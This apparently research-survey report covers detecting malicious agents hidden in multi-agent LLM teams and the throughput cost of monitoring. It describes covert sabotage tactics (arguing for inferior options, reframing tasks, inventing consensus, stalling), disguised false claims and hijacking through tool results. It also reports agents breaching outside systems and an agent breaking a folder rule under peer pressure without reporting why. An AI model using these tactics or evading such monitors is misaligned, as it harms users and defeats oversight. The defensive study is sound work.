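# Detecting malicious agents hidden in teams of AI agents, and what detection costs in throughput

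## Teams of language-model agents and how a malicious member gets in

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that work on a shared task by passing messages, drafts and tool results to one another. One member may be working for an adversary. Detecting malicious agents means finding that member from the traces the group leaves, even though it still appears to do its job. Every check takes time and computing power, so a monitored team may finish fewer tasks per hour than an unmonitored one.

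A language model on its own turns text into text. An agent is a language model run in a loop by software, which sends the model instructions and a task, carries out whatever the reply asks for (a web search, a file edit, a test run), feeds the result back, and repeats. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, emphasizes in a definition quoted by The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #1* that once the task is clear, an agent plans and acts alone, and checks its progress against results from its environment. *INFA-Guard* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into four parts: the underlying model, a role, a memory and a set of tools. An adversary can reach the agent through any of them.

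Teams of agents often do better than single agents but cost more. The AI company Cohere had agents rebuild 200 programs without seeing the source code. According to @IT's *GPT、Claude、Gemini「理想の上司」は？*, a single agent passed 52.1% of the hidden tests on average and a simple team passed 61.8%, but teams cost four to seven times as much. Team sizes vary widely. Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, describes 16 agents. Lin, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, describes hundreds of agents building a web browser for the software company Cursor, which Fortune (2026) covered in January. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports that OpenAI had put 10,000 agents on one mathematics problem by September 2026. OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, with tools for messaging them.

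### A ten-agent software team

A pipeline is a team of agents that pass work to one another to finish a shared task. For example, a user might ask a pipeline of ten agents (a planner, five coders, three reviewers and a tester) to add a password-reset feature to a web shop.

1. The planner splits the request into five pieces and gives one to each coder. Coder 3 gets the generator for the secret codes that the shop emails to customers.
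2. Each coder writes its piece and sends it to a reviewer with a short note. Reviewer 1 reads the work of Coders 1 and 2, Reviewer 2 that of Coders 3 and 4, and Reviewer 3 that of Coder 5.
3. The reviewer approves the code or returns it with comments.
4. The tester runs the approved code and reports the results to the planner, which either closes the task or hands out repairs.

The example is invented, but its parts are common. In *Analyzing Code Injection Attacks on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Development* (2025), a reviewer must also approve code before the tester receives it. In *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) built a general-purpose pipeline that also has ten members: an orchestrator, a planner, two researchers, an analyst, a coder, a reviewer, a critic, a summarizer and a validator.

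### Who decides, who talks to whom, and when

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Mole?*, distinguish three team structures by who holds control. In a centralized team, one coordinator divides the task and collects the results. In a decentralized team, the members talk as equals and settle the answer by discussion or vote. In a layered team, higher agents plan and integrate the work, and lower agents execute it. The software team is layered. It would become centralized if every draft went back through the planner, and decentralized if all ten members discussed the design and voted on it.

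Cursor first tried a team of agents with equal status, which claimed tasks through a shared file with locks to stop two of them taking the same one. Lin reports that twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three and avoided hard tasks. Cursor fixed most of this by separating planners from workers and adding a judge at the end of each cycle. This is one company's account of its own system, but it suggests why large coding teams tend to have some hierarchy, and so a few members with more influence than the rest.

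Topology is narrower than structure and means the pattern of who can send messages to whom. In a chain, each agent talks only to its neighbours; in a star, every agent talks to a hub; and in a fully connected group, every agent talks to every other. Ten agents have 9 links in a chain or a star and 45 in a fully connected group (n(n−1)/2 for n agents). A message can take up to nine steps to cross the chain, two to cross the star and one in the fully connected group. The software team has 14 links: five from the planner to the coders, five from the coders to the reviewers, three from the reviewers to the tester, and one from the tester back to the planner.

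In a star, a malicious hub can read or alter everything the members send each other, while a malicious member at the edge can reach the others only if the hub passes its work on. In a fully connected group of ten, a malicious member reaches all nine others directly, but they can all see what it wrote and object.

Timing is the remaining choice. In synchronous execution the team works in rounds: every agent reads the messages of the previous round and then replies. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, write this as

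$$R_i^{(t)} = M_i(P_i, Q, \{R_j^{(t-1)}\})$$

In round t, agent i's model M produces its reply R from its instructions P, the task Q and the last reply of every agent j that may write to it. Asynchronous execution has no shared rounds. Each agent has its own queue and starts a task once the work it depends on has arrived, so Coder 1 may deliver four times while Coder 5 delivers once. Carlini's 16 agents worked this way, each in its own endless loop with no orchestrator.

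In Cohere's tests, a leader that kept working while its workers ran finished 19.5% sooner than one that waited for their reports, with nearly the same score. But when a team works in rounds, a defender can easily compare ten replies from the same moment and look for the odd one out, which isn't possible when the agents work asynchronously.

### What counts as an injected agent

An injected agent is a team member that an adversary planted or took over and that now serves the adversary. As a member, it holds a role, and other agents on the team use its outputs. The adversary must control the agent itself (its standing instructions, its model, or the process that answers under its name), not just something the agent reads.

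In doubtful cases, it helps to imagine replacing the suspect with a clean copy of the model that has the proper instructions for the role and everything the suspect had read, including its memory and tool results. If the harm stops, the suspect was the cause. If the copy does the same harm, the material caused it and the suspect was honest. The distinction between a misled agent and a malicious one blurs over time, because an agent that keeps a hostile note in memory and acts on it in every task will look to the other agents much like a planted one.

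A malicious agent can join a team in several ways. Xie and colleagues consider both an agent that someone plants when the team's roles are assigned and one that enters during the run. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shadows in the Code* that companies may build specialist agents that others fit into larger systems, with nobody in control of the whole. Weak identity checks can also let a malicious agent in. According to Bappy and colleagues, pipelines commonly recognize an agent by its position in the workflow rather than by a credential. They examined 147 recorded runs without any attacker, and in 45 of them agents repeated failed tool calls with no check that the same endpoint answered the second time. If an attacker answered instead, the honest agents would see only a well-formed reply from the usual place.

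*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a systematization of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, lists four positions from which an adversary can act, including that of a team member. The software examples in the list below are added for this report.

| Position | What the adversary controls | What it could look like in the software team | Injected agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Content or services outside the team | Coder 2 follows a doctored manual for a code library | No. Coder 2 is honest and misled |
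| User | Requests through the normal user interface | The planner receives a request with a harmful purpose | No |
| Member | One or more agents | Coder 3 delivers a weak code generator with a tidy note | Yes, Coder 3 |
| Infrastructure | Shared machinery such as the message router, the memory store or the logs | Reviewer 2 receives code that Coder 4 never wrote | No, unless the machinery includes an agent |

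The last row needs its qualification because Yang and colleagues count the coordinator as infrastructure. In the software team, the planner is the coordinator, so a captured planner would fit two rows.

Tampering in transit is the case most likely to get an honest agent blamed. The adversary alters a message between sender and recipient without changing either model. Reviewer 2 sees bad code under Coder 4's name and has good reason to suspect Coder 4. Only comparing what Coder 4 sent with what Reviewer 2 received would clear Coder 4.

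An agent can also be misled in ways similar to the one in the outsider row. A tool may return false results, a shared memory may hold a false note, or a teammate may send a false message. In each case, the agent that acts on the false information is a victim doing its job in good faith. Zhou and colleagues draw the line differently and count an agent as an attacker if the adversary has corrupted its memory or tools. A detector with a good published score for finding "malicious agents" may therefore have partly found victims.

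A team that resists an attacker in one position may be vulnerable to an attacker in another. Wang and colleagues tested three software-building frameworks, all running the small model GPT-4o-mini, and measured how often they produced a program with working malicious behaviour. When the user was malicious and the agents were honest, this happened in 93% of cases for ChatDev, 71% for AgentVerse and 45% for MetaGPT. When the user was honest and agents were malicious, MetaGPT became the least safe, at 84% in the most damaging arrangement tested, compared with 71% for ChatDev and 45% for AgentVerse. Wang and colleagues attribute this to MetaGPT showing the user's request only to its first agent, which limits a malicious user, and to AgentVerse's group discussions, which stop any one agent from controlling a whole phase. Malicious agents did more damage in the coding and testing phases than in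 design, so Coder 3 and the tester deserve more attention than their rank suggests.

Research on how harm spreads inside teams goes back to 2024, when *Agent Smith* and *Prompt Infection* showed harmful instructions passing from one agent to the next. *NetSafe*, from the same year, found that the pattern of connections between agents affects how far such instructions travel.

### The source of harm and its honest carriers

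Suppose Coder 3 serves an adversary and writes a generator whose reset codes are too easy to guess. Reviewer 2 misses the flaw and approves the code. The tester reports that everything passes, and the planner writes in its summary that the reset codes are secure. The next day, Coder 1 copies the generator into another feature. Five agents now have the flaw in their output, but only Coder 3 is malicious. A detector that flags any agent that produces bad content will flag all five, or perhaps only Coder 1 if its copy is the only one inspected.

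Honest agents readily pass on harmful content. Bappy and colleagues ran 1,080 attacks on their ten-agent pipeline with three models. In two of the four attack types, the harmful content went through four to six hand-offs before it reached a stage that could have stopped it. The pipeline rarely got back to a correct answer after a successful attack, and the highest recovery rate for any model against any attack type was 22%.

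Identifying the source of an attack is necessary but may not end the harm. Zhou and colleagues call an agent "infected" if the adversary does not control it and its answer was sound at the start but harmful in a later round. They compared a defence against attackers alone with a defence against both attackers and infected agents. After three rounds, the attack success rate (here the share of agents behaving harmfully) was higher when the infected agents remained, by 11% for attacks through memory and by 30% for attacks through tools.

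They also prove that every infected agent has a neighbour that is infected or malicious, so an investigator can trace the infection back from agent to agent. The proof assumes that harm reaches honest agents only from their neighbours. If the source is instead a doctored manual that three coders read independently, no member of the team is responsible, and an investigator who assumes one is will accuse an honest agent.

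Tracing a failure to the agent that caused it is hard even when no agent is hiding its role. Guo, Long and Zhang (2026), in *BLADE*, study failure attribution, the task of finding which agent's mistake made a run fail. In one of their examples, a program correctly names Braintree and Honolulu as the US presidents' birthplaces that lie farthest apart. An agent misreads this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the error goes into the final answer. Knowing which message fed which is not enough to identify the agent at fault, because that agent had a correct source. Their method therefore examines selected hand-offs to determine whether the receiving agent introduced an error, passed one on or repaired one. Over five sets of failed runs, 1,228 in all, it named the responsible agent 66.8% of the time on average, the best of eight methods. It failed in about a third of cases even though the errors were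 natural mistakes or inserted by researchers, not the work of an agent trying to shift the blame.

Attribution tools may also define blame in a way that doesn't identify the malicious agent. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark for the same task, places the blame at the point where failure becomes inevitable, so a verifier that misses an error it was supposed to catch is responsible. By that rule, Reviewer 2 is to blame in the password case. That is a sensible answer for an engineer improving the pipeline, but the wrong one for a defender deciding which agent to remove.

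### What the defender can see

How well a defender can tell a source from a carrier depends on the defender's access. A defender with the least access may see only the task and the text that the agents produce. Xie and colleagues assume this level of access, as when a customer uses a team without seeing its members' instructions or hidden roles. Such a defender can judge whether Coder 3's note fits its code and can question Coder 3, but has to infer Coder 3's instructions and role.

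The operator of the team may have the shared files and the whole communication record, which shows who sent what to whom and when. With these, the operator can trace the bad generator from Coder 1 back to Coder 3. However, Yang and colleagues note that a global monitor may have to work from coarser logs than a local one that has its neighbours' detailed history, and that central oversight gathers sensitive information and control in one place. An adversary in the infrastructure position may also control the logs themselves, which would make them unreliable as evidence.

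The deepest access is to a model's internals, especially its activations, the numbers inside the model while it processes text. A customer who rents a model over the internet normally gets its text but not its activations. Xu and colleagues, whose detector reads activations, therefore need open-weight models, which the defender can download and run. They argue that this suits a growing class of systems that keep simple or private work on local models and send hard problems to the cloud. But in such systems the defender still can't read the cloud models' activations. Cursor's newer coding system, described in The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*, uses the strongest models as planners and cheaper ones as workers. If a similar team ran only its workers locally, the defender could read the activations of every worker but not those of the planner,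 which has the most influence over the other members.

Giving a reviewer more access does not automatically make it better at catching problems. Cursor gave one reviewer a worker's full transcript, another only the worker's output, and a third only the codebase. None of them caught everything, though they were more reliable together than alone. These reviewers were looking for ordinary mistakes rather than malicious behavior.

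## What it means for an agent to hide its intention

An agent hides its intention when it pursues a harmful aim while keeping to its apparent role and using ordinary language. In the software team, Coder 3 does this if it deliberately weakens the reset codes and sends them to Reviewer 2 with a tidy note like any coder would write. Xie and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it makes the team's work worse or more costly and the agent still sounds natural and acts in character.

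Reviewer 2 sees the code and the note but not the aim behind them. Honest agents also write bad code, so the definition is useful only if there is some way to tell whether an agent intended the bad result.

### Telling an aim from a result

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose a test of intention based on what an agent would do if circumstances were different. An agent intended an outcome if some other action would be just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. In their example, Bob sets fire to his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to get the money, because he would no longer want the fire if he were sure of the money anyway. The loss of the car was a foreseen side effect, since he would want the fire just as much if the car were sure to burn anyway.

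Agents can act for several reasons at once, so the full definition uses the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would make the other action just as good. The agent intends everything in that set, including any step it needs to reach its goal, so the definition covers the disguise as well as the harm. A malicious Coder 3 needs Reviewer 2's approval and could drop the careful note if approval were certain, while an honest coder would still have a reason to write it, because it wants its reader to understand the code.

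Suppose instead that Coder 3 is honest and believes its generator is sound. A guarantee that the codes would be weak would give it no reason to switch to another generator, so it did not intend the weakness. Whether an agent intends an outcome depends on what it believes. In an example Ward and colleagues discuss, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead but did not intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian.

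An over-cautious reviewer is harder to judge by observation. Suppose Reviewer 2 returns Coder 4's work four times, asking for more tests each time, and the feature ships a day late. Its comments could be identical whether it wanted correct code or a delay. If it wanted correct code, the delay is a side effect, and it would still reject untested code if it knew the feature would be late anyway. A reviewer that wanted the delay would approve at once in that case, since it would no longer need to cause the delay itself.

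Coder 1, which copies the bad generator in good faith, does not intend the harm, just as an honest coder that makes a mistake does not. But false information can also change an agent's aim. If Coder 1 reads a hostile note and adopts the aim stated in it, Coder 1 intends the harm from then on. It is still a victim by the replacement test, since a clean copy that read the same note would do the same. So an agent can have a hidden intention without being an injected agent.

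Other harmful behaviour may involve no aim of the agent's own. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, distinguish deception that an agent chooses for its effect on someone's beliefs from deception that is a learned response to a cue. For example, a model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice is probably not trying to make Alice believe anything. They also think it is unclear whether a model told to play a deceiver intends to deceive or is only following instructions in a fiction.

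That doubt applies to the experiments of Xie and colleagues, who made their malicious agents by giving an ordinary model covert instructions. It matters less for a defender, because the aim can belong to the adversary who wrote the instructions, and the weak reset codes reach customers either way. It matters more when interpreting a good detection score, because a detector that recognizes a model instructed to act as a saboteur may miss one that developed a harmful aim by itself.

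A group of agents can also do coordinated harm when none of them serves an adversary, in which case there is no planted agent to find. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on separate tasks coordinated and breached systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) attributed the breach to the models' narrow focus on solving the test, and neither of its accounts mentions a planted agent.

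### Do detectors find intentions?

Applying Ward and colleagues' test to a working team would mean changing the circumstances and watching what the suspected agent does. Many detectors take the simpler approach of measuring how far an agent departs from its teammates, its own past behaviour or a correct answer.

*BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) turns each agent's reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and scores each agent by how much it differs from the rest of the team. The detector trains only on honest teams. Honest replies with embeddings shifted in a random direction stand in for malicious ones, so nothing in the training data represents an agent's aim. If Coder 3 has already persuaded most of the team, the one honest agent that still objects could get the highest score.

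AgentXposed, a detector proposed by Xie and colleagues, estimates traits such as honesty from an agent's messages. When the estimates drift from a baseline, it questions the agent, which is closer to a test of intention. In one of their cases, a malicious agent argued that the answer to a history question was the Battle of Uhud, when the accepted answer was the Battle of Badr. AgentXposed lowered the agent's scores for honesty, agreeableness and conscientiousness, although an agent that sincerely held that view could have written much the same argument.

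Questioning also depends on agents accurately reporting why they acted. Laurmaa, in *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*, describes an experiment at the security vendor Check Point that gives some reason to doubt that they do. One agent worked beside ten scripted teammates and needed a file from a forbidden folder. It opened the folder in 44% of runs when no teammate went back on a promise to obey the rule, and in 98% when eight did. In more than 400 violations after such reversals, it never cited a teammate as the reason. This agent had no hidden aim, but questioning it would probably not have revealed what swayed it.

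It is also hard to test whether a detector finds intentions. Labelling an example as strategic deception requires claims about a model's beliefs and goals. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack examples they can label with confidence, and suggest putting the model in closely related situations to check whether its behaviour follows what it believes.

Experiments on teams avoid this problem because the researchers choose which agent receives the adversary's instructions and score detectors against that choice. The scores therefore measure how often a deviation belongs to the planted agent. This is useful, but it does not detect intent, and it works only to the extent that malicious agents deviate.

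### Four covert behaviours

Xie and colleagues studied four behaviours in which the deviation is small. Honest colleagues would see the following:

- Arguing for an inferior option ("suboptimal fixation"). A careful member keeps recommending a defensible choice over the best one. In a coding example, the team adds so much error handling that the program works but is inefficient and hard to maintain.
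- Shifting the question ("reframing misalignment"). A member offers what looks like a helpful clarification, and the team ends up with a coherent answer to something the user did not ask.
- Presenting invention as consensus ("fake injection"). A member refers confidently to a standard or common practice that does not exist. In their example the team builds on a fictitious software library, and the code fails when the user runs it.
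- Prolonging the work ("execution delay"). A member raises one more concern and asks for one more check. The team's answer stays about as good as before, but it takes far more time or tokens, the word fragments that models read and write and that providers usually charge for.

All of these can also happen innocently. Engineers can be too conservative, colleagues sometimes find a better question, and language models sometimes misremember libraries.

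To measure the damage, Xie and colleagues built teams from copies of one small model, GPT-4o-mini, and placed a single malicious member at a random position. They ran centralized, decentralized and layered teams on 100 questions from each of six datasets. MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro are multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning, GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, and HumanEval asks for short Python programs. Arithmetic tests calculation, and Biographies asks for factual descriptions of people. In decentralized teams the results were as follows, with accuracy in per cent:

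| Malicious member's behaviour | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K | Biographies | Arithmetic | HumanEval | Tokens per MMLU task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No malicious member | 85 | 58 | 96 | 70 | 62 | 84 | 6,503 |
| Arguing for an inferior option | 73 | 46 | 85 | 68 | 57 | 74 | 7,664 |
| Shifting the question | 79 | 50 | 89 | 61 | 55 | 51 | 7,279 |
| Presenting invention as consensus | 76 | 51 | 67 | 45 | 48 | 55 | 6,971 |
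| Prolonging the work | 83 | 57 | 95 | 73 | 62 | 77 | 10,941 |

Scores fall most on HumanEval, from 84% to 51%, when the malicious member shifts the question. A program that solves a slightly different problem fails its tests, whereas a multiple-choice question has fixed options, which leave less room to drift. Invented facts do the second most damage on HumanEval and the most on Biographies and GSM8K. With 100 questions per condition, differences of a few points could be chance, but these are much larger.

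The damage also depended on the team's structure, but no structure was safe. On HumanEval, shifting the question lowered scores by 33 points in decentralized teams, 16 in centralized teams and 14 in layered ones. On GSM8K, accuracy in layered teams fell from 94% to 73% under invented consensus and to 69% under reframing. Reframing lowered accuracy in decentralized teams only from 96% to 89%. Xie and colleagues' own GSM8K figures therefore don't support their conclusion that layered teams are considerably robust and keep high accuracy on that benchmark under every behaviour.

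Prolonging the work raised token use by 68% in decentralized teams and barely changed their MMLU accuracy. In layered teams, token use rose 53%, from 984 to 1,505 tokens, but this was still less than a quarter of what decentralized teams used without obstruction. A token count is therefore suspicious only if it is higher than normal for the same team and task.

The teams were small and used a model that is weak by late-2026 standards. Stronger teammates might notice more, and a stronger malicious agent might hide better, so the figures are better evidence that such behaviour can do damage than of how much it would do today. Because the malicious agent was placed at random, the averages also mix malicious coordinators with malicious workers. In decentralized teams, the damage from reframing grew with team size.

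### Does subtler behaviour do less harm?

Xie and colleagues describe a trade-off in which covert behaviour is harder to detect than overt interference but does less harm in the short term. Of their four behaviours, arguing for an inferior option was the easiest for AgentXposed to detect and prolonging the work the hardest.

On MMLU, the trade-off between harm and concealment roughly holds. In decentralized teams, arguing for an inferior option lowered accuracy by 12 points, inventing consensus by 9, reframing by 6 and prolonging the work by 2. But detection of these behaviours was tested only on MMLU. On HumanEval, the easily detected behaviour lowered performance by 10 points, while reframing lowered it by 33 and inventing consensus by 29.

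The averages over all six datasets and three structures show the same pattern as HumanEval. Invented consensus lowered accuracy by 13.4 points, reframing by 10.1, arguing for an inferior option by 8.8 and prolonging the work by 0.7. Arguing for an inferior option was the most detectable of the three behaviours that corrupt the answer, yet it did the least damage. Only prolonging the work then supports the trade-off, and only if harm means wrong answers. With 68% more tokens per task, a system limited by the number of tokens it can process per hour would finish about 40% fewer tasks, which is a serious loss for an operator who cares about throughput.

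Xie and colleagues also tested two undisguised attacks and found them easier to detect than the four covert behaviours, but their accuracy results cover only the covert ones. They have shown that disguise makes detection harder, but not whether it makes an attacker less harmful.

### False content that fits the role

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by largely the same researchers, suggests that disguise can make an attack more harmful. They introduced one false claim into teams built with six popular frameworks (LangChain, MetaGPT, AutoGen, CAMEL, CrewAI and LangGraph), using three kinds of task and running each combination 60 times. In some runs the claim was stated plainly. In others it was made to fit the team's work by presenting it as a matter of following the rules or as a security precaution. The attacker controlled a message rather than a team member,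 so the experiment separates the effect of the disguise from the effect of having an agent on the team.

The plain claim ended up in the final result in close to 0% of runs for most combinations, with a worst case of 46.7% for MetaGPT on mathematics. The versions disguised to fit the work ended up there in 77% to 100% of runs in five of the frameworks, but in only 32% to 52% in CrewAI. LangGraph has the same star topology as CrewAI, yet nearly all of the disguised claims reached its final results, so topology alone does not explain CrewAI's lower rate.

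Honest mistakes can spread just as far. To imitate one, the researchers gave the first or central agent of each team a plausible but outdated notice about a data source. The notice spread to every agent in five of the six frameworks, even though some teams included a reviewer. They model the spread of a false claim as

$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \big(1-s_i(t)\big)\Big[1-\prod_j \big(1-\beta\, a_{ij}\, s_j(t)\big)\Big]$$

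Here s is the probability that agent i has adopted the claim by round t, and a is 1 if agent j writes to agent i and 0 otherwise. β is the chance that one exposure convinces an agent, and δ is the chance that an agent drops the claim. The equation has no term for intent, so a lie and a mistake with the same β spread in the same way. Disguising a lie well makes it spread more by raising β.

Early on, the claim spreads if βρ > δ, where ρ (the spectral radius of the matrix of connections) measures how strongly the links reinforce one another. For four agents, ρ is 3 in a fully connected group and about 1.7 in a star. With the fitted values for AutoGen, β = 0.26 and δ = 0.10, βρ is 0.78 in the fully connected group, far above δ. The condition is unreliable for chains. In a one-way chain ρ is 0, so the condition predicts no spread, yet the outdated notice reached all four agents in MetaGPT's chain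 because each agent only had to pass it on once.

In a star network, how many agents the claim reaches depends heavily on where it starts. In LangGraph, it reached 100% of agents when it started at the hub and 9.7% when it started with an agent at the edge. In CrewAI, it reached 100% from the hub and 15.9% from the edge.

Having each agent review its own messages before sending them did little to stop the disguised claims. In MetaGPT, self-review raised the share of runs that ended without the claim from about 1% to 5% when the claim looked like a rule, and from about 11% to 19% when it looked like a security precaution.

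## What a detection rate measures

A detector that catches 95% of malicious agents may be excellent or useless, depending on how many honest agents it also flags and how rare malicious ones are. The rate also depends on the unit being scored. Some researchers score messages, while others score agents, rounds or whole runs.

### Six measures

Suppose an operator runs the ten-agent software team 100 times, and an adversary controls exactly one agent in each run. The runs then contain 100 malicious and 900 honest agents, and a detector sorts them as follows:

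| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Honest | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Five common measures come straight from these counts.

| Measure | Calculation | Value | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall (detection rate) | 95 / 100 | 0.95 | What share of the malicious agents does the detector flag? |
| False positive rate | 45 / 900 | 0.05 | What share of the honest agents does it flag? |
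| Precision | 95 / 140 | 0.68 | How likely is a flagged agent to be malicious? |
| Accuracy | (95 + 855) / 1,000 | 0.95 | What share of all agents does it sort correctly? |
| F1 | 2 × 95 / (2 × 95 + 45 + 5) | 0.79 | Are precision and recall both high? |

Accuracy can be misleading when most agents are honest. A detector that never flagged anyone would classify 900 of the 1,000 agents correctly, for an accuracy of 0.90 and a recall of zero. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either of them is low. It does not count the 855 honest agents correctly left alone, and it weights precision and recall equally, although missing a saboteur and removing an honest agent rarely do equal harm.

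All five describe a single threshold. Most detectors give each agent a score and flag the agents above some cut-off, so a lower cut-off catches more malicious agents and also flags more honest ones. The sixth measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), covers all cut-offs at once. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes it as

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(S^+ > S^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(S^+ = S^-)$$

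where S⁺ is the score of a random malicious case and S⁻ that of a random honest one. It is the chance that the malicious case looks more suspicious, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If the detector in the example gave only a yes or a no, its AUROC would be 0.95. An AUROC of 0.90 sounds similar, but in a team of ten it means that on average 0.9 of the nine honest colleagues score as more suspicious than the culprit. Removing the top scorer could then easily hit the wrong agent.

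### When malicious agents are rare

Every run in the example contained a malicious agent. If only one run in a hundred contains one, 100 malicious agents are spread over 10,000 runs, among 99,900 honest agents. The detector still flags 95 of the malicious agents, but it now also flags 4,995 honest ones. Precision falls from 0.68 to 0.02, and an investigator has to clear about 53 honest agents for every malicious one found.

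In general, if a share π of agents is malicious, r is the recall and f the false positive rate,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

A flag multiplies the odds that an agent is malicious by r/f, which is 19 here. Odds of 1 to 9 become 19 to 9, so the agent is probably malicious, but odds of 1 to 999 become only 19 to 999, so it is almost certainly not. The table applies the same detector to different shares of malicious agents, with recall, accuracy and AUROC staying at 0.95 throughout.

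| Share of agents that are malicious | Precision | F1 | Honest agents flagged per malicious one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.5 |
| 2% | 0.28 | 0.43 | 2.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.02 | 0.04 | 53 |

Studies of multi-agent teams tend to fall near the top of this table. For instance, Xu and colleagues tested teams in which up to 40% of the agents were under attack.

The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of ignoring how rare the thing a test looks for is. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) applied the idea to computer security and concluded that false alarms, not missed attacks, limit what an intrusion detector can do. In the example, at the lowest base rate, half of all flags would be correct only if the detector flagged fewer than one honest agent in a thousand.

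*StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for catching rogue agents, reports results close to those in the example. Its best detector, a language model acting as a judge, had a recall of 95.4% and a false positive rate of 5.6%. Because 8.1% of the test cases were rogue, about 60% of its alerts were correct. *StepShield* treats 8.1% as a realistic base rate, but if one case in a thousand were rogue, fewer than 2% of the alerts would be correct. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) also reports precision at a base rate of 8%, an estimate of the share of user requests to language models that are malicious. That share is a rough stand-in for how often agents misbehave, and a rougher one for how often a team contains a planted agent.

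Precision also depends on what the honest cases look like. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested detectors on records of tool calls from single-agent sessions, in some of which a hostile tool result had hijacked the agent. One simple detector, with an AUROC of 0.879, flagged 77% of the hijacked sessions and 19% of the honest ones. About half of the test sessions were hijacked, which gives a precision of 0.80. If only 2% were hijacked, precision would be 0.076, or 12 false alerts for each true one. At that same rate, precision would be 0.117 if all the honest sessions were ordinary and 0.039 if all were "hard negatives", honest sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. A team whose honest members often do unusual things would therefore get more false alarms than a published figure suggests.

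### Messages, agents, rounds and runs

Suppose the software team's ten agents each send one message per round for five rounds, and Coder 3 tampers with a single message. Then one of the 50 messages is malicious, as are one of the ten agents and the only run. The base rate therefore depends on whether we count messages, agents or runs, regardless of the detector.

The error rates change too. Many monitors check each message and flag an agent, or stop a run, as soon as one check raises an alarm. If each check has a false positive rate p and the errors are independent, n checks on honest work raise at least one false alarm with probability

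$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Gao calculates that a 5% error rate per check becomes a 22.6% chance of at least one error over five checks, 40.1% over ten and 64.2% over twenty. This assumes that the errors are independent, which they may not be. For n checks that each have an error rate of p, the combined rate stays at p if all the checks fail on the same unusual piece of work, and can reach np if they never fail together. The rate per message therefore doesn't determine the rate per agent or per run, however many messages the researchers test.

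*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) measured false alarms per call and per run in a team of two agents. One agent kept asking the other for a secret, such as an access token, which the operator had forbidden it to share. A detector read the second agent's activations before each call to the model. With a threshold that flagged 5% of calls in harmless control runs, the detector caught 82% of the calls that leaked the secret, and 24% of the calls it flagged were real leaks. But it raised at least one alarm in 59% of the runs in which the agent refused throughout. These runs had a median of 23 scored calls, so about 69% of them would have had an alarm if errors were independent. The actual figure was lower because false alarms tended to fall in the same runs.

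Whether 59% matters depends on what an alarm does. If each alarm sends a single call to a reviewer, the reviewer's workload depends on the rate per call. If an alarm halts the agent, most honest runs would stop. When Raghav raised the threshold until only about one in twenty refusing runs had an alarm, the detector caught 26% of the leaking runs. That figure is somewhat optimistic because Raghav chose the threshold using the test runs.

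Recall per agent measures whether the detector found a malicious agent, while recall per round also reflects how long that agent worked undetected. If Coder 3 works for the adversary in all five rounds and the detector flags it only in the last two, recall is 100% per agent and 40% per round.

A rate per run can also count an alarm about the wrong agent as a detection. Suppose a detector flags each of ten agents at random with a probability of 5%. It finds only 5% of the culprits but raises an alarm in 40% of attacked runs, so a study that counts every such alarm as a detection would report a recall of 40%. The detector also raises an alarm in 40% of clean runs, so a reader needs the false positive rate per run as well as the recall to see that it is worthless.

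### Catch rates at a fixed false positive rate

An operator rarely knows what share of agents is malicious but usually knows how many alerts the staff can check. If a team makes 10,000 runs a day, nearly all of them clean, and reviewers can handle 100 alerts, the threshold must flag no more than about 1% of clean runs. The operator can set it using clean runs alone. Recall at that threshold is the share of attacks that this amount of reviewing would catch. F1 doesn't measure this, because it depends on the share of attacks in the researchers' test set as well as on the detector's errors.

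*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) rejects F1 for this reason. Its benchmark has about 6,200 synthetic transcripts of a single agent working with a user and tools. In some, the user splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking steps (a decomposition attack). In others, a tool result contains a hostile instruction (a prompt injection). Most of the monitors are language models that read the transcript as it grows and rate its suspiciousness from 1 to 10. The paper reports the share of harmful transcripts that each monitor flags when it is limited to flagging at most 10% of the harmless ones.

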